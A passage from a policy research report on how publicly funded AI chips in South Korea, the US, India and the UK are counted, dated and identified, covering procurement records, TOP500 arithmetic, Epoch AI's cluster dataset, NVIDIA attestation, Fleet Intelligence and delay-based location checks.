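| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | 6,120 | 1,536 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200 | 2,040 | 384 |
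| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 2,296 | 760 |
| Total | 13,136 | 10,456 | 2,680 |

The NHN and Kakao figures come from the State of AI Report and add up to exactly the round's total of 10,080 B200s, so the chips that the two companies keep seem to have come out of the state-funded purchase, not separate orders. Naver's public share is less certain because it assumes that the government had no H200s there beyond the 2,296 offered to users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. On these figures, about a fifth of the chips went to the companies, which would explain why official figures for the same round can be either 10,000 or 13,000.

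Naver's share is larger in the second round. It signed an agreement with NIPA on 24 June 2026, covering 1,008 of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips and 3,112 B300s. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*, Naver will install the chips at its data centre and operate them until 2031. In return, it may use 1,576 of them, or 38%, for its own purposes, a right worth 245.7 billion won according to the headline.

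It is less clear who legally owns the chips. According to the coverage, companies order them in the first round and the government purchases them in the second, but the coverage mostly discusses rights of use. It is also unclear whether Naver's 1,576 chips are particular units in particular racks or just a share of the cluster's capacity. A register could mark each chip as public or private only if they are particular units, because a share of capacity doesn't correspond to individual chips.

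The state does check parts of the arrangement. Before choosing companies for the second round, the ministry planned to inspect applicants' data centres to confirm that they matched the proposals. The inspections would verify the space and power but not most of the chips, which would arrive later. The law firm Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026) reports that the ministry allotted 2,832 GPUs to 52 national projects and planned to review their use every month, taking chips back from projects that fell behind or used them for something else.

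A monthly review of use would probably reveal a missing server sooner than an annual audit, but it might not reveal that a server had been swapped for an equivalent one. None of this coverage mentions a public rule requiring companies to report delivery dates or serial numbers. NIPA's tender notice or its agreements with the companies could contain one.

### American laboratories and partnerships

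The US Department of Energy's national laboratories host many of the country's public supercomputers, and chip counts have been published for several of them. The State of AI Report lists 7,168 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in Perlmutter, at the NERSC computing centre in California, and 2,560 GH200s in Venado, at Los Alamos. The report treats its counts for national supercomputers as exact, but many of its figures for cloud companies and government-backed AI projects are estimates or announced commitments.

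The largest new systems, Solstice and Equinox, were still being planned in October 2026, so they had no installed chips to trace. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is due to host both, Solstice with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Equinox with 10,000. It was unclear from the announcement whether the GPUs would be paired with NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, so a later count could be as ambiguous as Isambard-AI's. The pairing is not always one to one. An early-access system for Doudna, NERSC's next supercomputer, has 144 Blackwell GPUs and 72 Grace CPUs.

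The records at Argonne will depend on who owns the chips. If the federal government owns them, its property rules should apply. If a company owns them and supplies computing time, the government could be closer to India's position, with good records of use but weaker records of hardware.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is further removed from any purchase because it gives researchers access to computing that federal agencies and companies contribute, including time on existing machines and cloud credits. Each machine's owner would normally keep its delivery records, while NAIRR's records would mostly cover projects and allocations. Adding a separate total for "NAIRR chips" would therefore probably count many chips twice, since they already appear under their owners' names.

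### Rented chips and double counting

Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate in *GPU Clusters* that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments that want a lot of computing quickly can rent some of this capacity and avoid a long construction project, but renting makes it harder to trace public money to particular chips.

In India's latest bidding round, the government plans to bring in 10,000 new GPUs, buy five years of time on them and pass that time on to researchers and start-ups, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The providers would still own the chips. If the government bought every hour for all five years, the total would be about 438 million GPU hours.

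An hour on an H100 is the same product whichever H100 supplies it, so over five years a provider could replace failed chips, move servers to another building or send the government's work to a different cluster without changing the bill. Pricing by chip type gives some protection, because a provider that switched users to a cheaper model would be charging for something it had not supplied, but it doesn't protect against replacement with the same model. The contract determines whether the provider must report such changes.

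Providers can also switch a chip from one customer to another. Officials told Business Standard that demand within India was too low and that the government would probably encourage providers to sell capacity to anyone worldwide at commercial rates. That seems a sensible way to keep expensive hardware in use, but it means that a chip on the national list could spend much of its time running foreign customers' jobs.

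Yotta's H100s, for example, are easy to count more than once. The official list includes 8,192 of them. Yotta's parent company reported the same number in operation in a US securities filing, and the State of AI Report uses that figure for Yotta's own fleet. The same report lists the Indian start-up Sarvam as renting 4,096 H100s from Yotta. Adding the figures for the national programme, Yotta's fleet and Sarvam's cluster would give 20,480 chips, but there are probably only 8,192.

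Future capacity has the same problem. In the fourth round Yotta offered 17,000 B300s, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. It has announced 20,736 B300s for a site in Greater Noida, near Delhi, and the 17,000 may well be among them.

The State of AI Report avoids most double counting by assigning chips to their owner or operator and listing renters separately. NHN's 7,656 B200s still appear twice in its data, once under NHN and again in a South Korean total of 260,000 chips, though the report flags the overlap. That total combines government and industry plans. NVIDIA describes the 13,000 GPUs at Naver, NHN and Kakao as the first deployment in the same national expansion, so adding them to the 260,000 would also count them twice.

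A cleaner method would count each chip once, by owner, and measure the public programme in GPU hours. India already publishes some data on hours. ANI reports that the mission had approved about 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by August 2026. All 45,081 listed chips could supply that in under nine days. The total may leave out the largest model-training projects, because Sarvam's 4,096 chips alone would use 9.3 million hours in about three months. Even so, the programme looks much smaller when measured in approved hours than in listed chips.

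Counting hours also has a weakness, since a government may pay to reserve chips that nobody is using. A useful record would list hours reserved and hours used separately, and still name the owner of the chips.

The table compares the public records of the four models. A gap means the public sources described above lack the answer, though the government or its suppliers may still hold it.

| Model | Which chip | From whom | When | Where now |
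|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: direct purchase and ownership (JUPITER) | 23,536 GH200s; no individual units | Bull and ParTec, with chips from NVIDIA | Contract date and planned start of installation; no delivery dates in the notice | Jülich |
| India: hours from approved providers (IndiaAI) | 45,081 chips by type and provider; no individual units | Providers and chip makers; no intermediate sellers | Bidding rounds and some installation totals; no dates for individual chips | Provider named, but no site on the official list |
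| South Korea: state-funded chips at cloud companies | First round: 10,080 B200s and 3,056 H200s; no individual units | Cloud companies, with chips from NVIDIA | Selection and some service dates; no dates for individual chips | Operators' data centres; public and company shares known only as totals |
| US: laboratories and partnerships (Solstice and Equinox) | 110,000 Blackwell GPUs planned | NVIDIA as chip maker | Still in planning in October 2026 | Not installed; planned for Argonne |

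## How researchers date and count chips from public documents

Britain, like the foreign programmes described above, does not publish purchase dates for individual chips. Outsiders have to work them out from documents written for other purposes, such as tender notices and supercomputer rankings, and they usually end up with a range of dates for a whole batch. The two UK clusters are a good test of this method because their public documents conflict with each other and, in places, with what the minister told Parliament.

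### From documents to a range of dates

A researcher begins by collecting everything public about a machine. Each kind of document has its own uses and its own traps.

| Document | Good for | Common trap |
|---|---|---|
| Tender or contract notice | Earliest likely order date | Publication can come before the signature or long after the award |
| Grant schedule | Planned quantities and deadlines | Plans slip |
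| Technical paper or slides | Delivery dates, layout, chip counts | Later phases are still forecasts |
| Supercomputer ranking | Latest date by which chips were running | The test may use only part of the machine |
| Parliamentary answer | An official count for a given date | The count may leave out chips that users can't yet reach |
| Information request | Invoices, delivery notes, asset lists | The holder may refuse, or may not have them |

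Information requests are the only method on this list that can bring out unpublished documents. The Freedom of Information Act covers British universities, so anyone can ask Bristol or Cambridge for a delivery note and should normally get a reply within 20 working days. The university can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests and that harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

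The researcher then breaks each document into single claims and notes when each was written and which date it refers to, to separate reports from forecasts. In slides from May 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote that phase 1 of Isambard-AI had arrived in March and that phase 2 would arrive in "late summer (July)". Only the phase 1 statement is evidence of a delivery. The phase 2 date was a forecast, and it proved wrong by many months.

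To set a range for when something happened, researchers need a document showing that it had not yet happened, which gives the earliest possible date, and one showing that it had, which gives the latest. For example, when the University of Bristol launched phase 1 in 2024, it wrote that the remaining 5,280 GPUs were still to arrive, so HPE can't have delivered all of phase 2 before then.

Finally, the researcher grades the result. Ten news stories that repeat one press release count as one source, and a benchmark result deserves more trust than a promotional timeline from two years later. The grade also depends on the question being asked. The State of AI Report sorts chips into deployed, installing and announced. Oracle told investors that it had delivered 131,000 GPUs to a site in Abilene, Texas, in one quarter, but the report lists them as installing because delivered chips may not be running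 yet. Delivery would have been enough to answer a question about procurement.

### Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has applied this kind of method worldwide. Its *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) documents the resulting dataset, which anyone can download. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the dataset's creators built it.

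Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned over 20,000 websites. The language model GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters, and removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. People then checked these and added systems from other lists, including TOP500. The dataset had 825 entries when the paper came out, but the team analyzed only 470. They left out 113 machines that were still planned, 99 that were mostly too small, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters and 15 whose existence was too uncertain.

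Epoch AI counts a system as a cluster only if it contains chips suited to AI work, stands on one continuous campus, and is large for its time. The system must have at least 1% of the theoretical performance of the largest cluster known when it started work. For systems after 2024, the threshold is fixed at the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The 168 superchips of Isambard-AI's phase 1 would therefore have qualified on their own only if the largest known cluster in March 2024 had no more than about 16,800 comparable chips. A dataset with this rule will miss many small public purchases and the early batches of some large ones.

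The dataset's main date is the "first operational date", which Epoch AI defines as when a user could first run a job on at least 80% of the cluster. Owners seldom announce this date. By default, Epoch AI enters the first date it can confirm the cluster was working, which it says is often a few months late. The dataset has no field for the date of order, delivery or acceptance. Even a perfect version couldn't have answered the question DSIT received, although it would have shown the date by which each purchase must have been made.

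Some fields are much fuller than others. The documentation covers 482 records:

| Field | Records filled |
|---|---|
| First operational date | 99% |
| Country | 97% |
| Number of main chips | 89% |
| Type of main chip | 59% |
| Owner | 59% |
| At least one source | 59% |
| Power capacity reported by the owner | 17% |
| Cost reported by the owner | 6% |

The date field is filled in for 99% of records, but a first confirmed sighting is enough to fill it. Chip type, owner and source are each filled in for nearly the same number of records, between 283 and 286, probably because Epoch AI conceals identifying details of Chinese systems. Its reasons, discussed below, also affect other researchers.

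Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset captures 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, based partly on estimates of chip production. Coverage varies a lot between owners. At the end of 2024 the dataset held about 43% of the H100s that Meta was reported to own and none of Apple's. Companies that sell or rent out chips have a reason to publicise big installations, while companies that use their chips internally have little to gain from doing so. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. That seems plausible for trends in the size of the largest machines, but a dataset this incomplete can't show that a particular chip is missing.

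### Dating the two UK clusters

In a Find a Tender notice of 10 November 2023, the University of Bristol described its contract with HPE for Isambard-AI as ready for signature. According to the minister's answer, all 5,448 chips were in operation in July 2025. If nothing else were public, a researcher could date the chip orders only to within this period of about 20 months.

The chips in Phase 1 are much easier to date than those in Phase 2. Phase 1's 168 superchips, 3% of the total, were running on 26 March 2024, about two weeks after the data centre that houses them arrived. The university's contract covered the whole machine, but DSIT told Parliament that its partners had ordered components in phases, so HPE may have ordered the other 97% of the chips from NVIDIA at any time before installing them.

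Other documents narrow the range at both ends. The University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025) reports that the university had installed all 5,280 phase 2 GPUs by 3 June 2025 and was starting to power them up that week, which removes about a month from the range. The forecast from May 2024 is more useful, even though it was wrong, because HPE could hardly have planned to deliver over 5,000 superchips in July 2024 without having ordered most of them by May. NVIDIA also lists "early procurement of critical hardware, particularly GPUs" among the reasons for the project's speed. HPE therefore most likely placed the phase 2 order between November 2023 and May 2024.

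The start of that period depends on the assumption that HPE reserved no chips before the contract was ready. It may have reserved some earlier, because it knew by mid-October 2023 that it had won.

| Event | Earliest | Latest | Most likely | Confidence in the most likely date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University signs the contract | 10 November 2023 | 26 March 2024 | Late November or December 2023 | High |
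| Phase 1 chips reach Bristol | 11 March 2024 | 26 March 2024 | Around 12 March 2024 | High |
| HPE orders the phase 2 chips | 10 November 2023, if it waited for the contract | 3 June 2025 | By May 2024 | Medium |
| Phase 2 chips reach Bristol | Mid-2024 | 3 June 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | Medium |

The last row gets only a medium grade because of its source. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* includes a timeline that shows phase 2 being installed in early 2025 and accepted in the middle of that year. But the same timeline puts the arrival of the phase 1 data centre in late 2024, while the engineers had recorded it in March. The university may have meant the phase 2 data centre. Another of its articles, *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2025), dates the delivery of phase 1 to summer 2024. That could refer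 to the service rather than the hardware, since Gilham's *Going fast*, a set of slides from the Bristol centre, shows the first users joining in August and September 2024. A technical paper that engineers wrote within weeks of the event is a better guide than their university's later publicity when the two disagree.

If these dates are right, the phase 2 chips may have been installed half a year or more after they were ordered, with builders preparing the site for part of that time. The university did not break ground until June 2024. So the date a cluster starts working can be a poor guide to when someone bought the chips.

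A delivery note for phase 2 would narrow its arrival date from a range of about a year to a single day, or to one day for each lorryload, and might list serial numbers. An invoice would add a billing date and show whether the university paid on order, delivery or acceptance. Neither document would necessarily show when HPE placed its own order with NVIDIA. HPE's purchase order would, but HPE is a private company, so researchers can't use a freedom of information request to get the order directly from HPE.

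Dawn has no comparable contract notice, but its chips are easier to date. Intel wrote in November 2023 that the machine had 1,024 GPUs in 256 nodes, and that the project had gone from concept to its first ranking test in under six months, with installation taking less than four weeks. Kornet reported in *Dawn*, a set of Cambridge slides from around December 2023, that the team took three weeks to get from delivery of the nodes to the ranking runs. The slides mention benchmarks in October. The chips were therefore probably ordered between April and October 2023, and the nodes probably arrived in September or October. "Concept" is a vague starting point, and Intel had a reason to make the project sound quick. Still, a range of about six months for the entire machine is much better than anything DSIT offered.

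### Counting chips from a ranking

Rankings can also help researchers count chips. TOP500 lists the number of processor cores, the small units inside a chip that do the calculating, but not the number of accelerator chips. Pilz and colleagues calculated chip counts by dividing core counts by the number of cores in each chip model, and they checked the method on machines whose chip counts they already knew.

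For example, Phase 1 of Isambard-AI entered the June 2024 TOP500 ranking with 34,272 cores. Dividing by its 168 superchips gives exactly 204 cores each, 72 in the Grace CPU and 132 in the GPU. A year later, the TOP500 entry for the full machine had 1,028,160 cores. At 204 per superchip, that makes 5,040 superchips, 408 fewer than the official total.

The missing 408 chips were probably not used in the test. The university had only started powering up the full system that month, and operators often run a ranking test on whatever is ready. But a researcher without any other source would have concluded that Isambard-AI had 5,040 chips. It is safer to treat a ranking figure as a minimum. This one shows that at least 5,040 chips were working by June 2025.

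For Dawn, the method gives the wrong number of nodes. Each node has 96 CPU cores and four GPUs with 128 cores each, or 608 cores in all. The 156,864 cores in TOP500's *Dawn* entry would fill exactly 258 nodes, with 1,032 GPUs. Dawn has 256 nodes, and Kornet reports that the test used 243. Perhaps Cambridge submitted a planned configuration or counted spare servers, but no public document explains the difference. The entry's core count stayed the same in every ranking from November 2023 to November 2025. TOP500 may have just carried the old result forward, so the unchanged count isn't evidence that nobody added or removed chips in those two years.

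Estimating chip counts from the number of cabinets can also give the wrong total. Epoch AI's documentation quotes a description of Frontier, an American supercomputer, as having 74 cabinets with 128 nodes each and 9,408 nodes in total. But 74 cabinets of 128 nodes would hold 9,472 nodes. At four GPUs per node, the difference is 256 GPUs. Epoch AI uses the stated total, which seems sensible because some cabinets may be only partly full.

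If nobody has published a chip count, a researcher can try to infer one from a computer's power or cost. Pilz and colleagues estimate a cluster's power by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 2.03, to cover the rest of the server, and then by a factor for the building, which is 1.10 for 2025. Applying this formula in reverse to Isambard-AI's five-megawatt limit, at 600 watts per superchip, gives about 3,700 chips, which is a third too few. The 2.03 comes from an NVIDIA server, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a single multiplier doesn't suit every design. Cost is an even less precise guide, since the 90% confidence interval for their hardware cost estimates is roughly a factor of three in either direction.

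### Testing the official counts

The minister's answer gave no number of chips for Isambard-AI in July 2024 and called the cluster "under construction". By then phase 1, with 168 chips installed, had been running for over three months and ranked 128th in the world. In slides from that month, Alam (2024) listed phase 1 as installed in March.

There are two reasonable explanations. DSIT may have been describing the cluster as a whole, in which case "under construction" was fair, since 97% of the chips had yet to be installed and building work on the main site had started only the month before. Or it may have counted only chips that outside users could access. Gilham's timeline supports this second explanation, because the first users of phase 1 joined in August.

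Dawn's figures fit the explanation about users better. The minister gave a figure of about 400 Intel chips for July 2024, well under half of the 1,024 that Intel had counted in November 2023. The table lists Dawn's public figures in order. Where a source gives only the number of nodes, the chip count is based on an assumed four chips per node.

| Date | What the figure covers | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
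| October or November 2023 | 243 nodes in the ranking test | 972 | Kornet |
| November 2023 | Whole machine | 1,024 | Intel |
| Around December 2023 | 16 nodes in early access | 64 | Kornet |
| July 2024 | Early access and commissioning | About 400 | UK Parliament |
| 2025, before launch | 100 nodes open to pilot users | 400 | UKRI |
| July 2025 | Whole machine at launch | About 1,024 | UK Parliament |

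The decisive row is UKRI's call for pilot users, which offered them 100 of Dawn's 256 nodes while development work continued on the rest. Each node has four GPUs, so the offer covered 400 GPUs, the same as the lower figure in the official answers. UKRI opened the call six months after July 2024, so it doesn't directly prove the earlier arrangement, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Dawn almost certainly had all its chips in 2023, and the figure in the official answers rose from 400 to 1,024 because Cambridge opened the machine to more users.

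Cambridge's own statements also fit this reading, because they refer to different stages. In insideHPC's *Dawn Rising* (2024), Paul Calleja, the university's director of research computing, called the machine "deployed and ready to use now". University of Cambridge's *Dawn* documentation dates early access to January 2024, and University of Cambridge's *UKAEA and Turing get early access to Dawn* (2024) describes developers from two organisations trying it at a workshop on 1 March. The minister's statement that July that Dawn was "not yet publicly operational" was still accurate, because a small group of invited users isn't a public service. By Epoch AI's definition, however, Dawn was already operational at the time of the ranking test, which ran on 95% of its nodes. Two defensible dates for the same event are therefore about 20 months apart.

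So the official counts for July 2024 appear to describe the service accurately but to be misleading as a guide to purchases. Anyone who read them as counts of purchases would date all of Isambard-AI's chips to between July 2024 and July 2025, including 168 that had arrived before July 2024.

The sources also disagree slightly about the total. The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gives Isambard-AI 5,444 GPUs instead of 5,448. The difference of four GPUs is exactly one node, so somebody may have left out a node with a special role, but a typing error is just as likely. The minister's "approximately 5,448" is consistent with both figures.

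### Chinese contracts for restricted chips

Researchers use the same kinds of document to look for chips that a buyer was not supposed to have. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined contracts from Chinese universities and research institutions. The study covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, when the United States required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China and normally refused to grant one.

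C4ADS found that these institutions had procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips worth 11.9 million renminbi (about $1.7 million, or $30,000 per chip). The buyers were in six cities, from Beijing to Kunming, and often used regional resellers with no established licence to sell NVIDIA products. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s, a model the United States has restricted since October 2022, for a communications management platform.

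The most important finding for the method is that the restricted GPUs were often hidden inside large orders covering many products and suppliers, so a search for contracts with "GPU" in the title would miss them. The contracts may not prove that this was deliberate, though. Bristol's notice didn't name its chips either, and nobody there was evading export controls. Universities tend to buy complete systems, which makes chip purchases hard to identify whatever the motive.

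Of the four examples that C4ADS describes in detail, only the A100 contract had been awarded and lists a number of restricted GPUs. Another was a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, which the university had not yet awarded. The other two involve networking equipment and a facial recognition server, with no GPU model or count. C4ADS provides the documents for three of the four on request but doesn't link to them, so a reader can't quickly check how it reached 56.

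The contracts also give the date of a sale within China, which may differ from the date the chip entered the country. An A100 that a reseller supplied in 2025 could have crossed the border before the restrictions began or come from another Chinese owner. Proving an illegal export would require the chip's shipping history.

The C4ADS study's count of 56 is tiny compared with an estimate, cited by Pilz and colleagues, that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in a single year. The study is better evidence of how a channel works than of how much passes through it, so its total is best reported as "at least" 56.

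### Missing notices, failed orders and vanishing pages

A researcher who finds no contract notice may be looking too early. The University of Bristol awarded the contract for Isambard 3 on 29 March 2023, but the notice in Contracts Finder (2024) appeared ten months later, on 30 January 2024. The notice for Isambard-AI was voluntary, and the university had published no earlier notice specific to that contract, relying instead on a 2021 notice for the whole purchasing framework. Without the voluntary notice, the dating above would have had to start from the engineers' recollections.

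The opposite error is to count chips that never arrived. The State of AI Report gives several examples. Yotta had B200s and 2,048 H200s on order when its parent company filed to list shares in the United States. The registration was withdrawn in January 2026, and neither set of chips is confirmed. The British company Nscale was due to start a service with 2,304 GPUs in Norway on 30 August 2025, but there is no confirmation that it did. Calleja had hoped that Dawn would get a second phase in 2024 with ten times the performance, but Cambridge's next AI machine, Zenith, followed only in 2026.

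Researchers can sometimes identify a doubtful figure with simple arithmetic. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported a plan for 36,000 GB200s in Malaysia, run by Aolani Cloud. In September 2026 Aolani announced that 22,000 new GPUs would bring its total to over 48,000. This implied that it had only about 26,000 already, so the State of AI Report removed the 36,000 from its charts.

Documents can also disappear because researchers have used them. Pilz and colleagues report that owners of Chinese websites cited in public reports have removed information, and that some pages have been replaced with malware. Chinese organisations stopped submitting machines to TOP500 in 2022, presumably to attract less attention and avoid American sanctions. In response, Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit. A Chinese cluster the size of Isambard-AI and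 one with 4,600 chips would therefore both be listed as having 5,000.

This protects the sources but makes the work harder to check. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data, much as C4ADS offers its contracts on request, but other readers have to take the figures on trust. For systems it doesn't conceal, Epoch AI generally links to an archived copy of each source, so the evidence survives if the owner edits or deletes the page. A British researcher would be wise to do the same, since the best evidence on Dawn's 400 chips, UKRI's call for pilot users, is a web page for a scheme that closed in December 2025.

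## How an individual chip is identified and its location checked

Tender notices and rankings can be used to date a batch of chips, and sometimes to count it, but not to identify one superchip among the 5,448 in Bristol. That requires reading an identifier from the hardware. The hardest identifier to fake is a secret key inside the chip, which can't be listed on an invoice. Purchase records usually contain the identifiers that are easiest to fake.

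### From an order line to a secret key

| Identifier | Who can read it | What it proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on a purchase order | Buyer, seller and auditors | Somebody ordered a quantity of a model | It covers no particular chip |
| Label on a server | Anyone in the room | A box with that label is there | Stickers are easy to copy |
| Board serial number | A technician with the server open, or an administrator through software | Which circuit board is in the server | Several GPUs can share a board |
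| Software-readable identifier (UUID) | An administrator | Which GPU the software reports | A dishonest administrator can alter the output |
| Secret key inside the chip | Nobody, though outsiders can test for it | The chip that holds the key is answering now | The chip must be running, and its maker must vouch for the key |

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly used non-working replica servers, with copied manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. An inspector who read only the labels would have recorded every server as present. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

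The serial number on the circuit board is better, but it doesn't always identify one GPU. The manual for NVIDIA's command-line tool warns that GPUs on the same board might share a serial number. It recommends using either the UUID, a long code that belongs to a single GPU, or the PCI bus ID. The PCI bus ID is an address inside the server, so a replacement chip in the same slot would normally have the same one. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, a monitoring service, list a fix for duplicate serial numbers on GB200s, which combine two GPUs with one CPU. A register that relied on serial numbers alone could have merged two chips into one entry.

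An administrator in Bristol could probably use a short script to collect the UUID and serial number of every superchip within a day. DSIT could then have a list of the chips there now, but without dates. The numbers pass through an operating system that the administrator controls, so an outsider would also have to trust the administrator, although a secret key removes most of that need.

### How a chip proves its identity

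Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the firmware it runs (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware). The chip signs the proof with a private key, which is stored inside it and is designed so that nobody can read it out. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which is in a certificate that NVIDIA vouches for.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* gives the procedure in outline, and *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, breaks it down for Hopper chips:

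1. The verifier, meaning whoever wants the proof, sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip measures its firmware. Each measurement is a kind of fingerprint, a short value that changes if any part of the firmware changes. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce and returns them as evidence.
3. The verifier checks the chip's certificate, then the certificate that vouches for it, and so on up to a root certificate that belongs to NVIDIA. It also asks an online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
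4. Using the public key, the verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. A recording of an old reply would fail at this point.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for genuine, unmodified firmware.
6. If all the checks succeed, the verdict is a pass. NVIDIA's remote service signs its verdicts so that other people can rely on them.

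NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields in the verdict for each GPU, as of version 3.0 of the format. Most are true-or-false results of the checks above. The others include the hardware model, an identifier for the device, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging tools are switched on. No field records the purchase date, buyer, current owner, export licence or location. The only dates in the certificate fields are expiry dates.

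A genuine GPU with untampered firmware would pass attestation whether a smuggler carried it over a border last week or a university bought it lawfully in 2023. To connect the result to a purchase, someone must have recorded the chip's identifier when it changed hands. If HPE's delivery papers for Bristol listed those identifiers, attestation could show that the chips in the cabinets are the ones HPE delivered. Without such a list, even if all 5,448 passed, that would show only that they are genuine NVIDIA chips with untampered firmware.

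The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates and publishes the reference values. NVIDIA supplies local verification software, so an operator can run the comparison on its own computer, but the reference values still come from NVIDIA. This reliance seems fine for an auditor who wants to catch a dishonest reseller, but a government worried about NVIDIA itself would gain much less from the comparison.

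### What Fleet Intelligence records

NVIDIA sells most of the chips in the public clusters described so far, and its Fleet Intelligence service comes closest to an off-the-shelf chip register. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service for monitoring GPU health, including power use, temperature and errors, and made it generally available in May 2026. As NVIDIA described it at release, an operator installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. The agent is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings. Its code is open source, so an operator can check what it collects, and NVIDIA (2026) publicly lists it under the Apache licence. The service is free and runs integrity checks daily or on request.

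The inventory report is the part most relevant to provenance. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists its fields, which include the GPUs' model, serial numbers and UUIDs, the server's city and coordinates, and the result of the latest integrity check. The inventory report has no field for the seller, owner or purchase date.

It does record when each server enrolled, and keeps the original date if the server leaves and enrols again. If a machine enrols as soon as it is running, that date is the latest that the chips first seen in it could have been bought. This can't be done for Isambard-AI, because all its chips were in service by July 2025, about ten months before the general release. It could help with the national supercomputer due in 2028, if DSIT buys NVIDIA chips for part of that machine and the host agrees to enrol them.

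Operators can also give the report to an auditor. NVIDIA's *Reports* explains that the service can sign an inventory so that a third party can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A signed inventory can still contain false entries, though. NVIDIA's *Inventory* shows that two of the labels, the "compute zone" and the "node group", come from the operator's agent. If an operator labelled a server "Bristol" and put it in Birmingham, NVIDIA would sign a report with "Bristol" in it. A doctored serial number could also appear in a signed report unless attestation verified it.

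That matters for Isambard-AI because its GH200s are Hopper chips. According to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, the agent supports Hopper GPUs but can attest only Blackwell or later ones. Bristol could use Fleet Intelligence to list its chips but not to prove their identity. Hopper chips do have keys, and NVIDIA's separate tools for confidential computing, which protects data during processing, can attest the chips. Bristol would have to find out whether those tools work on a GH200 cluster without disrupting research jobs.

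India has a similar problem. H100s and H200s, both Hopper models, make up at least 54% of the chips on IndiaAI's official list, so Fleet Intelligence could inventory but not attest them. The 8,192 B200s are Blackwell chips and could be attested, assuming Yotta has installed them. South Korea is better placed, since 10,080 of the 13,136 GPUs in its first round are B200s.

### Who has to use it

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but NVIDIA later moved to require it for some cloud companies. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, which get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require the service at all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin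 (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the stated aim was to combat smuggling and that the service already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. Argonne's planned Solstice system alone would have about that many.

NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain how it would check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that NVIDIA also did not disclose any penalty for companies that fail to comply.

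As worded, the requirement doesn't cover publicly owned clusters. Neither the University of Bristol nor the research centre that operates JUPITER is a cloud company. Dawn, Zenith and Sunrise couldn't use the service anyway, because their accelerators come from Intel and AMD. The requirement may cover some publicly funded chips held by private companies. Yotta, which rents out AI chips in India, would probably count as a neocloud, and so might some of the companies that supply AIRR's planned cloud service. Naver and Kakao are harder to classify because they are large internet companies that also sell cloud computing.

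If this reading is right, a government could have better chip records for the computing it rents than for the computers it owns. Bristol could enroll voluntarily, but it would need a reason to do so.

### Measuring distance by delay

A chip's secret key can also be used to check roughly where the chip is. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The chip has to sign the reply, because otherwise any computer near the landmark could answer for it.

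Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the challenge, the signal has travelled to the chip and back in that time, so the chip can be at most 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres away.

If a landmark in London gets a reply from a GPU in 4 milliseconds, the GPU is within 400 kilometres. That range includes Bristol, Paris and Brussels but not Edinburgh, so a short reply doesn't show which country the GPU is in. If a landmark in Manchester also gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, Paris and Brussels are ruled out, because both are more than 500 kilometres from Manchester. The area within 400 kilometres of both landmarks covers most of England and Wales and a sliver of the French coast.

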